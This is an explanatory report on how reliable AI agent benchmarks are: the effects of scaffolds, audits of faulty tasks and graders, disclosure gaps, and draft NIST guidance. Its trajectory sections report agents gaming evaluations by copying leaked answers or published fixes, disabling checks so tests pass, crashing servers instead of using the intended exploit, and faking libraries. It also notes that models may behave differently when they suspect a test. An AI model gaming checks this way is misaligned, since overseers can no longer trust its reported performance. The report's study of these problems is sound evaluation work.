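Reliability is at least 0.935 for agents on every benchmark, but ranges from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, two randomly chosen models would appear in the right order only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability for models most on the airline tasks, by 0.097, and almost not at all on the two benchmarks that already have about 300 tasks.

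The researchers also estimated how strongly the same models' scores in two different scaffolds would correlate. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench Hard from a change of scaffold, but the 34 models tested there differ so much in ability that a large jump by one of them leaves most of the order intact.

Scaffolds can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. In a joint analysis of all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model, after accounting for the average strength of each. They found no evidence that models differ more in average strength than scaffolds do, or the reverse.

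A benchmark can rank agents reliably even if their scores are unreliable. If another team draws a harder set of tasks, every agent's score falls even though the order stays the same. This matters to anyone who compares a score with a fixed threshold, such as a minimum success rate for deployment. Absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and their reliability was close to zero on several.

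### Spreading tasks over more benchmarks

A model that is unusually good at software repair ranks too high if SWE-bench is the only test of general ability. In the joint analysis, consistent differences between models had a variance of about 0.61. A ranking based on one benchmark and one scaffold also reflects three other sources of variance: models' strengths on that benchmark (0.27), the general fit between model and scaffold (0.13), and fit that appears only on that benchmark (0.30). The reliability of such a ranking therefore can't exceed 0.61/1.31, or about 0.46, even with unlimited tasks.

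Using nine benchmarks divides the first and third of these by nine, which raises the limit to 0.76. Hardy and colleagues project 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine when both designs have the same total number of tasks. By the same estimates, using a second scaffold throughout would raise the limit for nine benchmarks to about 0.84. The low figure for a single benchmark concerns ability across many kinds of agent tasks, so it isn't a criticism of SWE-bench as a test of software repair.

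Spreading tasks across benchmarks can also save money. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000. The researchers projected that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, which is 83% less. To check this approach, they drew 15 tasks from each benchmark at random, 500 times. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but a different model ranked first in one sample out of six. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the full set includes the sampled tasks.

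The joint analysis estimates each model's general ability, and these estimates agreed with rankings on four outside benchmarks better than simple averages did. The mean rank correlation (tau) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the averages. But three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the difference was not statistically significant on any of the four. Simple averages were also at a disadvantage because only nine of the 54 models had been tested on all nine benchmarks, so a model's average depended partly on which benchmarks it was tested on.

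Adding benchmarks helps only if they rank models differently. Shi and colleagues picked benchmarks one at a time from their 54, always adding the one least correlated with those already chosen. After they had picked 12, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. They conclude that about a dozen well-chosen benchmarks provide most of the independent information. But a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained, so the other 42 aren't necessarily redundant.

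### Thin data and assumed distributions

These estimates come from very uneven data. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the comparison across benchmarks depends heavily on the general scaffold that eight benchmarks share. On USACO, the 13 models form only 14 agents, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. The estimated reliability of 0.375 for a ranking of models on USACO therefore depends mostly on the statistical assumptions.

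Two or three scaffolds are also too few to estimate how much scaffolds vary in general. The 95% interval for the agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the true agreement could be near zero or fairly substantial. The theory also treats scaffolds as random draws from a population, but the leaderboard's developers usually paired a general scaffold with one built for the benchmark. Two similar commercial products might agree much more than such a pair.

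The results also depend on the assumed distributions. Hardy and colleagues assume that every kind of effect follows a normal distribution and is independent of the others. They use Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the likely size of each variance. When they compared five methods on GAIA, the estimated share of variation due to scaffolds ranged from 2% to 47%. Their main method gave 19%, and a conventional fit of the same equation gave 3%. Because differences between scaffolds count as signal in a ranking of agents, the high reliability for agents may be partly due to the prior.

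The log-odds scale matters most when scores are very low. On SciCode, where every model scored below 10%, the difference between solving one of the 65 tasks and solving five is about as large in log-odds as the difference between 50% and 84%. A reliability of 0.811 is therefore possible even when models differ by only a few tasks.

Most combinations of model, scaffold and task also ran only once, so the analysis can't separate chance variation between reruns from effects specific to one combination. *MedicalHarness* repeated every run, so it can separate them, but its tasks are fixed, so its shares don't include the uncertainty from how the tasks were chosen. A design with several scaffolds, repeated trials and a large sample of tasks would cover all of these sources of variation, but the number of runs would multiply with the number of scaffolds, trials and tasks.

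Reliability depends on the set of models being compared as well as on the benchmark. If the variance of the models' log-odds in the worked example fell from 1 to 0.25 and everything else stayed the same, the reliability with 50 tasks and two scaffolds would drop from 0.76 to 0.44. A benchmark that ranked a mixed group of models well can therefore fail to rank the few leading ones well, even with the same tasks.

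## Audits of tasks, graders and trajectories

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in *τ-bench*. In the tasks it passes, a customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that an agent built on GPT-4o scored lower, at 35%. Reruns would not reveal this flaw in the benchmark, because the do-nothing agent would get the same score every time. To find it, evaluators have to audit the tasks, the grader and the agents' trajectories.

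### Faults in tasks and graders

An instruction can leave out something the grader checks. One task in SWE-Bench Pro requires a security scanner to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two agents used the name of its folder, Sample.app. This fitted the instruction, but the grader accepted only Sample. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) added the missing rule in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, and all five agents they then tested solved the task.

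Graders can also accept wrong work. *Veritas* (2026) introduces a system for writing graders and audits existing ones. One grader, for a genetics task, calculates precision only over the genes that belong on the correct list, so an agent could add thousands of wrong genes without losing marks.

Graders can also reject correct solutions. In CRustBench, where agents translate programs from C to Rust, Shi and colleagues found a task whose grader requires one particular hand-written interface, so a correct translation fails if it defines its functions differently.

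Environments become less reliable after release. OSWorld's grader checks for particular elements on live websites, and by 2025 changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the benchmark's Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points. But 13 of 46 is 28%, so the estimate is right only if the agent would have solved all 13 broken tasks.

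Agents may also find the answer without solving the task. In Cybench, an agent has to obtain a secret string by breaking into a system or examining its files. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had read one of these strings in a configuration file left accessible by accident.

A trial can fail for several reasons at once, so auditors need a rule for when to blame the task. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) counts a task as faulty if the agent needs something that isn't in the instruction, the files provided or standard knowledge of the field. The agent can't see the tests, so it has no other way to learn what they require. The task is still faulty if the agent made other mistakes, but running out of time because of a slow method counts as the agent's error.

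### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 audit

Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, its developers reviewed the tasks by hand, checked them with language models and tested them for exploits. Within months, there were more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) then audited all 89 tasks using three agents. The first gathered the task files, old trajectories and users' reports. The second looked for faults and proposed repairs, and the third challenged these proposals and ran the reference solution. Human maintainers decided which repairs to accept.

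The audit found defects in 28 tasks, or 31%, and some tasks had more than one. In 16 tasks, the grader didn't match the instruction. For example, one task was to speed up a database query, but its grader also failed any agent that changed a single byte of the database file, which the instruction didn't forbid. Twelve tasks depended on packages, websites or other outside resources that had changed, and eight had an unsuitable environment, often with too little memory or time.

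The researchers tested 19 agents on both the original benchmark and the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, though the two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. No agent moved more than three places, and the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979.

If results on the 61 unchanged tasks stayed the same, the repairs raised the average score by 4.2 points, and five tasks contributed 3.4 of those points. Success on a task that requires one file to run as both C and Python rose from 5% to 80%. Success fell on ten tasks, in some cases because the old grader had been too lenient. In a typesetting task, a broken environment had left the grader with nothing to compare the output against, so it accepted wrong work. The repair reduced success on that task from 53.3% to 36.7%.

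Where resources had been too tight, the maintainers raised them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution needed, but more than half of the failed trials on version 2.1 still ended at the time limit. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and most of this gap disappeared when the agents had up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. A generous time limit, like the one in Terminal-Bench 4.0, can therefore change a comparison of scaffolds as well as the scores.

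### Why scores change more than rankings

A task that nobody can pass lowers every agent's score. Let $f$ be the share of faulty tasks, $s_a$ agent $a$'s success rate on the sound tasks and $d_a$ its success rate on the faulty ones. Its score is

$$(1-f)\,s_a + f\,d_a$$

Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are impossible, and three agents solve 80%, 70% and 60% of the others. They score 64%, 56% and 48%. These scores are 12 to 16 points too low, but the order is right. The order changes only if the agents differ enough on the faulty tasks. For example, if the grader's hidden requirements happen to match the second agent's usual behavior and that agent passes half of the faulty tasks, it scores 66% and ranks first.

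The repairs to 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 helped strong agents more than weak ones, because 19 of those tasks were hard. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over seven points more than the trend among the 19 agents and climbed three places.

A correlation of 0.958 leaves room for such moves. If there are no ties and $\Delta_i$ is the change in agent $i$'s rank, Spearman's formula for $n$ agents is

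$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \Delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With 19 agents, a Spearman correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, as if every agent had moved 1.6 places. Some of this movement is probably chance, since closely matched agents also change places between reruns. The old ranking was good enough to tell strong agents from weak ones, but not to choose between agents with adjacent ranks.

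### Why the hardest tasks are often broken

Shi and colleagues built Harbor-Index by narrowing the 6,627 tasks from their large study to 82.

| Step | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Converted benchmarks | 6,627 |
| Keep tasks on which three leading models succeed in at most a third of 18 trials | 1,311 |
| Gemini 3 Flash checks that the grader matches the instruction and that the difficulty is genuine | 307 |
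| Fourteen human reviewers apply the same criteria | More than 110 |
| Three senior reviewers select for difficulty, diversity and insight | 100 |
| At least two senior reviewers study each task's trajectories, then repair or drop faulty tasks | 82 |

The human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. This share can't be generalized to all agent tasks, because selecting difficult tasks also selects impossible ones. If only 5% of the original tasks had been impossible, those 331 tasks would all have passed the difficulty filter and made up a quarter of the 1,311 candidates. The filter also tends to remove tasks with lenient graders, because these tasks look easy, so the reviewers would have seen few of them.

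Faulty tasks make up a larger share of an agent's failures as the agent improves. If one task in ten is impossible, those tasks account for 18% of failures for an agent that solves half of the other tasks, and 69% for one that solves 95% of them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how problems with CORE-Bench surfaced once agents had reached high scores.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The company withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

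Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), including 89 that they removed. The 66% is not an estimate of how many tasks gave wrong results, because in 223 of the 480 the only task-specific change was to grading files, for example to stop the grader from running irrelevant tests, and another 15 got changes that fixed no defect. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code succeeded 99.4% of the time on the remaining 642 tasks, so nearly all of its failures on the old version must have come from the tasks, the grader or the limits.

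Auditors disagree about what to repair when an instruction and a grader conflict. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench more often changed the grader, because adding the grader's requirements to the instruction can give away part of the solution. Dan and colleagues corrected the instruction or dropped the task. They never changed a test to fit an instruction, because a weaker test measures something else. After they corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text. Relaxing the grader seems better when the conflict is over an arbitrary detail, such as the exact wording of a log message, and correcting the instruction seems better when it is over something a user would care about.

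### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned known faults from 17 benchmarks and earlier studies into a checklist for developers. It is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent has solved the task.

To test task validity, evaluators check that tool versions are fixed, that nothing remains from earlier trials, that the agent can't reach the answers and that a reference solution works. They also look for odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass difficult ones. Tests of outcome validity depend on the type of grader. A grader that searches for a phrase should not accept "not guilty" for "guilty", or a list of every possible answer. One that compares databases should accept every correct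 final state and check that the agent changed nothing else. If the grader is a language model, developers should measure its accuracy and consistency.

Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Besides the faults in *τ-bench* and OSWorld, they measured these effects, including one in CVE-Bench, which they revised separately:

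| Benchmark | Fault | Score too high by (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests inside a password-protected archive without the password | Up to 100 |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | A database attack counts if a certain command appears in the log, even if it never ran | 32.5 |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | 31 |
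| WebArena | The grader accepts answers padded with irrelevant text, and some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 |

These numbers aren't all comparable. The 31 points for KernelBench come from re-examining code that an AI system actually produced, while the 100 points for SWE-Lancer are what an agent could gain by replacing the tests. It would therefore make no sense to subtract 100 points from published SWE-Lancer scores.

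Two simple checks would catch many faults: the reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. Every task in SWE-Bench Pro V2 meets both conditions. But a grader can meet them and still accept incomplete work. *Veritas* reports that on 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the reference solution still got full marks after the auditors removed one block of its changes. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, six of the 66 tasks they audited accepted a deliberately corrupted output. In MCP-Atlas, which uses a language model as grader, the verdict on identical input changed in 72 of 500 tasks, so scores could vary even if the agent's work didn't.

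### What trajectories reveal

To find out how agents reached their answers, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches trajectories for behaviour that researchers describe. They used GPT-5 to examine 1,634 trajectories from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench. In eight cases, agents on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, found the correct answer in an online copy of the benchmark or in a paper, though at least two did not use it. On the other two benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible values into their code instead of calculating them.

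Docent also revealed that benchmark data had leaked into the *τ-bench* scaffold that the team discarded. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official repository, and its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. The team had spent about $1,000 running the scaffold before finding the leak.

The researchers checked samples of the trajectories that GPT-5 had flagged. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 on *τ-bench*, and all 31 flags for agents that had checked their own work on CORE-Bench. They did not measure the accuracy of the flags for shortcuts and leaked answers. They also did not measure how many cases GPT-5 missed, so there may have been more than eight cases.

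CAISI searched its own old trajectories with a similar tool. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. Under this definition, an agent can cheat without intending to deceive, even if no rule forbids what it did.

| Benchmark | How the agent succeeded | Share of trials (%) |
|---|---|---|
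| Cybench | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real repair, for example by disabling a check | 0.2 |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server with a flood of data instead of using the intended weakness | 4.8 |

Human reviewers confirmed every successful case, but CAISI acknowledges that the tool may have missed others, so the shares are lower bounds. CAISI gives no error rate for the tool. The counts are small. On SWE-bench Verified, they come from two trials by o3 and five by o4-mini. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models tested on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded.

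These low rates come from models released by 2025 and don't carry over to newer ones. In the runs that Liu and Han discarded, agents with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials (71%), while those with Claude models did so in only 4 of 445. Liu and Han found these cases by searching the agents' commands for requests that retrieved the fix. The DeepSeek and Qwen agents passed 96% of the trials in which they fetched the fix, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network. Copying may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of trials may have involved different kinds of tasks.

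Blocking access gives a better estimate of how much copying matters. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the official solution in 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. Copying was therefore decisive in at most about a third of the cases, and probably fewer, since some reruns would have failed by chance even with access.

After Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, some agents that couldn't download a software library built a fake one. These trials passed in the agent's own container but failed when the researchers applied only the submitted changes to a fresh copy, because those changes didn't include the fake library.

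Recent models also often generate text saying that they may be being tested. If they behave differently when they detect signs of a test, good behavior in test trajectories is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

### What audits miss

Automated auditors miss faults and raise false alarms. The workflow that Buchanan and colleagues used on Terminal-Bench 2.0 flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the final list of repairs. Those 20 are 71.4% of the listed tasks and 57.1% of the flagged ones. The workflow had helped to produce the list, so it may well miss more on a new benchmark. It flagged 14 of 34 tasks from an early version of Harbor-Index, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of them. The reviewers also found three faults that the workflow had missed: a wrong answer key, a grader whose verdict varied by chance and a question with two plausible answers.

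Some faults appear only when an agent submits good work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives the example of a grader that looks reasonable until it rejects a correct result listed in a different order. Examining failed trials led Dan and colleagues to flag 39 tasks that they had not flagged from the instructions, tests and solutions alone.

An audit of only failed trajectories can find correct work that a grader rejected, but not wrong work that it accepted. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has this limitation because it examines 150 trajectories that benchmarks had scored as failures. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) covers both kinds of error. For instance, its auditors look for graders that check only the places along a route and so would accept a driving route when the task requires a walking route.

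Trajectories also can't reliably show whether a model memorized a published solution during training, because the model can write the solution without looking anything up.

An audit can't anticipate later changes to packages and websites. Less expensive models disagreed widely about which Terminal-Bench tasks had decayed, so Buchanan and colleagues rely on rerunning the reference solution. Maintainers can do this automatically, but it reveals only changes that affect the reference solution or its grading. If an update breaks another valid method, agents that use it start to fail while the reference solution still passes.

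## What papers disclose and what official guidance asks for

The auditors of Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro had the task files, graders and trajectories, but readers of a published score often have only a paper and a code repository, which may not be enough to repeat the run.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for what seemed to be the same model. One team had used the official scaffold and the other a custom one, and the official scaffold's version label had changed in the meantime. Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite after an afternoon of reading.

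### An audit of twelve papers

They then examined the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four static. They scored each paper in five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, and averaged the scores over the fields that applied to that paper.

| Field | Needed for full marks | Agent papers (average) | Static papers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
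| Benchmark identity | Exact version of the benchmark and grader, and the number of tasks | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | Scaffold version, prompt, tools, stopping rule and exact container image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | At least the sampling method and the number of attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Named categories with counts, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
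| All applicable fields | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20. None of the eight reported the tokens, time or money used to run the agents, though AgentBench gave an approximate number of model calls.

Without the scaffold field, the agent papers' average would be slightly lower, at 0.36, so the field does not pull the average down as Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest. The cost field exaggerates the gap between the two groups. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing power and carbon emissions of training, while SWE-bench got zero although its paper also reports training time. With both fields left out, the agent papers still average less than the static ones, at 0.48 compared with 0.71.

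One auditor scored every paper in a single pass, and some scores are inconsistent. SWE-bench and AgentBench both stated how they sampled answers and that they made one attempt per task, and neither gave the run date or the software that served the open models, but SWE-bench got 0.5 for inference settings and AgentBench got 1. Such a difference changes a paper's overall score by 0.1 but the average for agent papers by only about 0.01. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor had only the abstract and the repository's introductory page.

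The small sample is a bigger limitation. Most of the agent papers date from 2023 and 2024, and the audit didn't cover later papers or leaderboards that report new scores on these benchmarks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a representative audit would need 50 to 100 papers and a second auditor.

Full disclosure also doesn't make a result correct. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the original airline tasks in *τ-bench*, and another team with a complete record of those tasks could reproduce that score exactly.

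### Why a tag or an alias is not enough

None of the eight agent papers identified its container image by a digest. Evaluators often download an image by its name and a tag, such as "latest", but the publisher can move the tag to a different image at any time. Suppose one team tests an agent in March and the publisher updates Python under the same tag in June. A second team that follows the same instructions in July gets a different environment, and readers could not detect the change from either team's paper.

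A digest is a string of characters calculated from the contents of the image. If any file changes, the digest changes too, so a team that requests an image by its digest gets either the same image or an error. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, publishes the command for building its image. Build instructions like this are less reliable than a digest because two builds can produce different images. A digest doesn't cover what the agent downloads during a trial, and it is useless if the publisher deletes the image and nobody has a copy.

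Model aliases such as "gpt-4o" cause the same problem, since providers sometimes replace the model behind a name, as Kapoor and colleagues found. Outsiders can't calculate a digest of the weights because they don't have them. A run date may show that two papers tested different models, but it doesn't make the older model available again.

### NIST AI 800-2

Official guidance on these questions is recent and mostly voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. It is meant mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents, and it has three stages:

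1. Define the objective and select benchmarks.
2. Design the protocol, write the code, run the evaluation and debug it.
3. Analyse the results, share the details and data, and state claims with suitable qualifications.

In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, an organisation concerned with safety standards for agents, praised the draft's treatment of agents. According to the comment, the draft counts the scaffold among the settings of the evaluation protocol and covers budgets for tokens, time and money, as well as when to stop an open-ended task. However, the draft gives no guidance on when to repeat an evaluation after a model or scaffold changes.

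The researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft concentrates on what models can do, with too little on how reliably they do it. The researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also asked for the robustness and confidence tests from their reliability study, and for reports of the worst failures as well as the average.

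Whether repeated trials should be compulsory depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If evaluators can afford $N$ trials and make $k$ trials of each task, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{k\,\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reruns}}}{N}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}}$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and $\sigma^2_{\text{reruns}}$ is the average variance between trials of one task. The variance rises with $k$, so evaluators who want to estimate average success and have plenty of tasks should try each task once. But one trial per task can't show whether an agent is consistent, so a company that needs dependable results has to pay for repeats. If a benchmark has only 89 tasks, repeats are also the only way to use a larger budget.

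No final version of AI 800-2 seems to have replaced the draft by early December 2026. The list of notices from NIST's AI centre doesn't include one, but it also omits the notice of the draft, so this is weak evidence. The centre has since moved on to other kinds of evaluation, and in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) NIST opened a separate draft for comment until 22 February 2027.

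### The International Network and the EU Code

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, written for outside evaluators who use existing tests. For agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2, an example protocol by METR, the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, and the benchmark checklist by Zhu and colleagues. One is a draft and two are research papers, so an evaluator has to combine their advice. Network members also discussed unsolved problems in testing agents when they met in Seoul that month, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

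For the tests it covers, the document recommends keeping full logs from the model being tested and from any language model that grades its work. Evaluators should record the model version, provider, exact version of the evaluation code, prompts, settings and scoring rules. They should also label each run as debugging, development or final, so that nobody mistakes a trial run for the reported result. The list omits container images, which is a serious gap for anyone who applies it to agents.

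The Network suggests detecting a badly served model by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This can catch a faulty set-up, but evaluators who look for errors only when their scores differ from the developer's will tend to end up with scores that match. They should look just as hard for errors when the scores already match.

Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps signatories show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the score reflects what the test was meant to measure and not, for example, a bug or a leaked answer.

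The NIST draft and the Network's document are both voluntary, and both leave the number of trials to the evaluator's judgement and budget. The draft covers how to analyse results. The Network's document doesn't cover how to interpret them, so it doesn't specify how close a second team's score has to be to count as a reproduction. It also doesn't specify which practices evaluators with little money should prioritise, or whether using a cheaper, reduced version of a test is good practice.

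### A complete record for one evaluation

In this invented example, a team tests one agent on OpsTasks, a benchmark of 120 terminal tasks. The record extends a template by Moghadasi and Ghaderi with several fields, including memory, internet access, reasoning effort and results by task. The identifiers are shortened.

| Field | Entry | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | OpsTasks 2.1.0, commit 7c1e04 | Which version of the instructions did the agent get? |
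| Tasks | All 120 | Did the team leave out expensive or difficult tasks? |
| Grader | Tests at commit 91af3d, in a separate container; every check must pass | What counted as success, and could the agent change the tests? |
| Scaffold | ShellLoop 3.2.0, with the full prompt and tool descriptions attached | Which software and instructions surrounded the model? |
| Context | Summarised above 150,000 tokens | What could the model still read late in a trial? |
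| Limits | 200 model calls or 60 minutes, both stated in the instruction | When did trials end, and could the agent plan for it? |
| Container images | List of 120 digests, one per task | Which packages were installed? |
| Machine | Two processor cores; 4 GB of memory guaranteed, kill limit of 12 GB | Could methods that need a lot of memory work? |
| Internet | Blocked inside the container | Could the agent look up a solution? |
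| Model | example-model-2026-09-14, from the developer's own service | Which version did the team request, and from whom? |
| Model settings | High effort; default temperature; at most 32,000 tokens per reply; no seed available | Did another team use the same settings? |
| Run dates | 12–14 October 2026 | Which later changes by the provider can't have affected the result? |
| Trials | Three per task, averaged | Is the score for single attempts or the best of three? |
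| Repeated trials | Seven, all because a container failed to start | Did the agent get second chances after real failures? |
| Result | 60.0%, with a standard error of 3.9 points calculated from task averages | Did the team treat repeats as separate tasks? |
| Results by task | 56 tasks solved three times, 18 twice, 12 once and 34 never; full list attached | Did the agent fail the same tasks each time? |
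| Failures | 87 wrong results, 34 timeouts, 15 without gradable output and 8 refusals | Would more time or a different scaffold help? |
| Cost | 324 million input tokens at $2 per million and 7.2 million output tokens at $10; $720 in total | What would the run cost at other prices? |
| Logs | Records of all 367 trials, with a checksum | Has anyone removed or edited a trial? |

A reader can calculate figures that the team didn't report. The agent solved 46.7% of the tasks all three times and 71.7% at least once. The cost was $2 per trial and $3.33 per success. Another team can test a different agent on the same tasks and use the attached list to compare the two task by task.

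The original template accepts a hash of the system prompt, a short code calculated from its text. A reader can use the hash to check whether a copy of the prompt is genuine but can't reconstruct the prompt from it, so publishing the text is better. If the prompt is a trade secret, the hash at least shows whether the prompt changed between two runs.

Filling in such a record by hand is error-prone, and the evaluation harness already contains most of the entries. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote about 30 lines of code for each of two systems, SWE-agent and BrowserGym, to save a record after every run. They also provide a program that checks a record's format, but it would accept an implausible value such as a temperature of 999. They expect automatic records to improve disclosure more than stricter peer review would, because the gaps they found were omissions rather than false statements.

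### What closed models keep out of the record

Even the complete record identifies the model only by the name the team requested. If the team ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it could add a checksum of the weights and the exact version of the software that runs them. With a closed model, the provider controls the weights, their numerical precision and how requests share a processor. The provider may also add instructions or filters that customers can't see, and some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning.

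Evaluators can look for changes by rerunning a fixed set of tasks at intervals, but they can detect only large changes with a small set. If an ordinary rerun changes the result on 13% of tasks, as it typically did on the hard repairs in Liu and Han's experiment, evaluators using 50 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 14 points. They would usually miss a drop of three points, which could still reverse the order of two close competitors.

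Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can rerun the test. If the evaluators have kept the agent's trajectories and finished work, others can still check the grading and look for shortcuts, but they can't find out how the agent would have done with more memory or a different prompt.

A closed model used as the grader creates the same difficulty. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether language models steer home buyers by race when they recommend houses, using another model as judge. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA describes the judge's possible withdrawal as a significant operational problem and asks for documented procedures for replacing it. One such procedure would be to have the old and new judges grade the same stored answers while both are available, which would show how much of a later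 change in scores comes from the new judge.
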